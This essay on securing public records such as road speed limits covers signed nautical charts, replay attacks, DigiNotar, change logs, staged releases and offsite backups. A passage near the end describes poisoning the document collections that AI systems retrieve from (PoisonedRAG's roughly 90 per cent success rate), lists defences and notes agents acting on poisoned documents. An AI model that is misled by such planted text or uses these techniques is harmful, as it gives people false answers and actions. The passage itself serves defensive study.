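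Governments also withdraw records on purpose. At the end of January 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, took down web pages and datasets to comply with President Trump's order on gender, and in February a federal judge ordered it to restore pages that doctors had sued over. The Environmental Protection Agency removed EJScreen, a national map of pollution and the people living near it. In May the weather agency NOAA stopped updating its list of disasters that had cost a billion dollars or more. In August the Department of Homeland Security closed a public portal that mapped infrastructure such as hospitals and fire stations.

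Outsiders saved much of this. Harvard's law library published a copy of more than 311,000 federal datasets, and volunteers put a working version of EJScreen back online. This was legal because US government works have no copyright in the United States. In Britain, Royal Mail's rights over addresses hindered even an attempt to build an alternative address file.

But a saved copy starts going out of date immediately. The disaster list is a rare exception. The non-profit Climate Central hired the scientist who had run it and was able to resume the updates because most of the underlying data was still available. Nobody outside a council can continue its record of speed limits, so such records need a legal duty to publish, about a year's notice before any closure, and an open licence that lets others keep using the last complete copy.

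### Signing an official chart

The International Hydrographic Organization's S-63 scheme has protected electronic nautical charts with digital signatures for about two decades. The issuer uses a private key to compute a code from the chart file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits. Changing a single depth in the chart makes the check fail, and an intruder without the private key can't compute a new code that fits.

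1. **Master key.** The IHO holds a private master key and publishes the matching public key. Each ship's chart display needs that public key before it can check anything.
2. **Certificates.** Each distributor, such as a national office or a regional centre, makes its own pair of keys. The IHO signs the distributor's public key, which turns it into a certificate.
3. **Signing.** The distributor signs every chart and every update, and sends its certificate with them.
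4. **Checking.** The display checks the certificate with the master key, then the chart with the distributor's key. It rejects a file that fails.
5. **Expiry.** The distributor also encrypts the charts and sells a permit that unlocks them on one display until a set date. After that date the display warns that the chart may be out of date and that the crew must not use it as their main means of navigation.

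A ship needs only one key in advance to check charts from dozens of countries. A road record could work the same way, with the transport ministry holding the master key and each council signing its own orders. Under the ISO standard for electronic traffic rules, the responsible organisation is already expected to sign them.

Expiry dates prevent replay attacks, in which someone sends a genuine but old file. Last year's record of Mill Lane, with the speed limit at 50, still has a valid signature. The custodian can sign a short statement every day giving the current edition number and expiring after, say, three days. A car that receives an old edition without a fresh statement can then detect the problem.

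A custodian that goes offline can't sign new statements. If statements had expired after three days, an outage like Ukraine's would have made every car reject a good copy for weeks. When a statement expires, a vehicle should therefore keep the record but drive more cautiously, for example by following the lower of the posted and recorded speed limits.

Keys and cryptographic methods also become less secure over time. S-63, the security standard for electronic sea charts, relies on SHA-1, a method of computing short codes from files. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 code. A successor standard uses newer methods, but new chart displays on ships don't have to support it until 2029. Cars stay in use for many years, so each should leave the factory able to accept new methods and with a spare master key that the custodian has never used.

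### Valid signatures on false entries

A valid signature doesn't show that an entry is true. In January 2013 the American minesweeper USS *Guardian* ran onto Tubbataha Reef in the Philippines, and the Navy had to cut up the ship to remove it. The official digital chart had placed the reef about eight nautical miles from its real position, but any signature on the chart would have been valid. The Navy still blamed the officers, who had a more accurate chart on board and didn't compare the two.

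A valid signature does not show that the right person used the key. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch firm that vouched for websites, and issued more than 500 false certificates with genuine signatures. Someone used one of them to spy on Google users in Iran. The Dutch government had also relied on DigiNotar and had to replace the certificates on its own sites.

### Catching and containing a bad change

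Browser makers responded to cases like DigiNotar's by requiring firms to enter certificates in public logs, so that Google can look for certificates it never ordered. A custodian can publish a similar log of every change to the record, linking the entries with codes as *ContextNest* does for document histories. Outside bodies should keep copies of the latest code, so that nobody can rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

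If an intruder raised the speed limit on Mill Lane to 80 in the national record, the council's own software would find a change in the log that the council hadn't made. The log doesn't prevent the change, but it could cut the time it takes to discover it from weeks to minutes. For registers of people or property, the log should contain only the codes, because a permanent public list of changes would expose people's private lives.

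Slovakia's land registry alerts owners when the record of their property changes. This service was offline from the attack until 6 November, so owners got no alerts when the risk of tampering was greatest. A custodian should restore change alerts early, and preferably run them on separate machines.

Separating editing from approval stops some bad changes before they go out. The person who enters a limit shouldn't hold the key that signs it, and signing can require two officers on different computers, so one stolen password, even for a top-level account, is not enough to publish a change. Approval can still fail, as it did in August 2018, when the map firm Mapbox briefly showed an antisemitic name for New York City to users of Snapchat and other apps. A vandal had put the name into OpenStreetMap, and volunteers there had already removed it. Mapbox's software flagged the edit, but a human reviewer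 let it through.

Releasing updates in stages limits the harm from errors that remain. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already gone to everyone at once. Sending it to 1 per cent of those machines first would have crashed about 85,000. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases.

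Releasing changes in stages delays urgent ones, so a road custodian should use stages mainly for changes that reopen a road or raise a limit. A new closure can go to every vehicle immediately, unless its batch closes more than, say, 1 per cent of a county's roads. A person should confirm a batch that large before it goes out, because an attacker could otherwise stop traffic with false closures.

### Copies abroad and rehearsed restoration

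Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers, including the land register, in a data centre in Luxembourg. A 2017 treaty gives the site protection like an embassy's, so the host country can't search it. This suits a country that worries about invasion, but for a record of speed limits an ordinary hosting contract abroad would probably be enough, as long as different staff hold the passwords to the copy.

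A custodian needs older backups as well as last night's. The attackers in Ukraine probably spent months preparing, and if they had changed entries in October, every later backup would have contained the changes. The custodian should keep monthly copies for at least a year, on media that nobody can erase remotely, and compare them with the public log.

The Slovak case suggests rehearsing the restoration of the whole service. Once a year, staff could load a copy onto new machines with no connection to the old ones, check a sample of entries against their signatures, and time how long it takes until a test car receives an update. It is better to discover a 50-day delay in a rehearsal than in a real outage. According to VÚGK's report, the institute tested each restored service, outside experts tried to break into it, and staff fixed the problems they found before it went live. The institute spent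 only €114,655 on new servers, so labour and testing probably caused most of the delay.

### Poisoned maps and document collections

Signatures protect entries that a custodian makes, but many maps also accept reports from the public, who need no key to send them. Deliberately adding false reports or documents to such a collection is called data poisoning. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show traffic jams on empty streets by pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin.

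Gang Wang and colleagues showed in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016) that software could pose as cars on Waze, a navigation app that relies on drivers' reports, without any real phones. A single fake device could report false jams and make the app reroute real drivers, and the researchers found ways to create large numbers of them. As a defence, they proposed that phones confirm over short-range radio that they have been near one another. Real cars build up many such contacts over time, while simulated ones mostly have contacts with each other. The method sharply reduced the attacks in simulation. It would use battery power and reduce privacy somewhat, and it would work worst on quiet roads, where an honest driver meets few others.

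Poisoning also works on the document collections that AI systems search for answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Wei Zou and colleagues (2024) put five false texts per question into collections of millions, and the models then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. Newer models may be harder to fool than the 2023 and 2024 models in the study. But the problem has probably not gone away, because genuine but outdated documents have led even GPT-5.5 to abandon correct answers.

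The researchers tested several defences.

| Defence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question before searching | Attack still succeeded in about four cases out of five or more | One extra model call |
| Remove duplicate texts | No effect, because the false texts differed from each other | Almost nothing |
| Filter out text that looks unnatural | Caught few false texts without also discarding many genuine ones | Lost documents |
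| Give the model 50 texts instead of 5 | Success fell to about 40 per cent | Ten times as much text to read |

A later approach, from Chong Xiang and colleagues' *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), resisted attack better. It had the model answer from each document separately and then combined the answers, so that one or two false documents couldn't outvote the rest. For some questions, they could prove that no false text, however worded, would change the result. The method requires a model call for each document and is somewhat less accurate on clean collections. It also fails once most of the documents are false, which an attacker can easily arrange for a road that few websites mention.

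Official records are easier to defend, because software that already queries the custodian before the web can also reject any closure that lacks the council's signature. This check matters most when the agent acts by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) lists "a poisoned document that becomes an action" among the failures that spread from one part of a system to the next.

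Attackers can also time false edits to a volunteer map so that a republisher copies them before volunteers remove them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5 per cent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, even if volunteers removed the edits soon afterwards. A republisher can avoid most such edits by taking only those that have stood for two days, but its map will then always be two days behind.

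### What to publish and what to keep secret

Officials often respond to an attack by releasing less information. In Kyiv Independent's *Massive Russian hack on Ukrainian database shows cracks in digitalization drive*, a security expert complains that the authorities gave no details, although hackers reuse their methods in other countries. Slovensko.Digital, a watchdog for government technology, writes in its 2025 report that the public still lacks a full picture of the causes of the attack on Slovakia's office. Other Slovak agencies tested their own systems after the attack, according to TASR's *NBU*, but without a full account they had to guess which weaknesses to look for.

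A custodian can justify keeping private keys, network layout, unfixed weaknesses and personal data secret. It has little reason to hide the data on public roads, the log or the design of its signatures, since a sound signature design stays secure when everyone knows how it works. When a record is public, others can also back it up at no cost to the custodian, as the American datasets show. Incident reports should be published once the repair is finished. The FAA published a preliminary cause eight days after its outage, so airlines and other countries' agencies could learn from it.

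### One record or several

Critics of Ukraine's registers blamed centralisation. A cybersecurity specialist told the Kyiv Independent that single points of failure were a well-known design mistake. Oleh Burba, who coordinates the integration of the registers for an EU-funded project, replied that the system linking them had not been damaged and had protected the exchange of data. The Slovak case suggests that keeping systems separate is not enough to protect them. Twelve unconnected systems stopped together because they depended on the same office.

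Suppose that 100 councils each run their own server, and that each server has a 10 per cent chance a year of a 30-day outage. Together they lose an average of 300 council-days of service a year. A central record can afford night staff and security tests that a small council can't. If that cuts the chance of the same outage to 2 per cent, the average loss falls to 60 council-days a year. But about once in 50 years, all 100 councils lose access to their data in the same month.

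It is better to have one place where each council's entries change and several independent places to read them. Several rival records would also protect against the failure of any one source, but two cars could then follow different limits on the same street. If each council signs its entries, a car can check the signature and take the file from a university, a map firm or a server abroad without having to trust any of them. The copies need different operators and different software, since Britain's air traffic system lost its backup in 2023 by running the same program on the same data. If each copy cost 200,000 a year, two would add 4 per cent to a record that costs 10 million a year.
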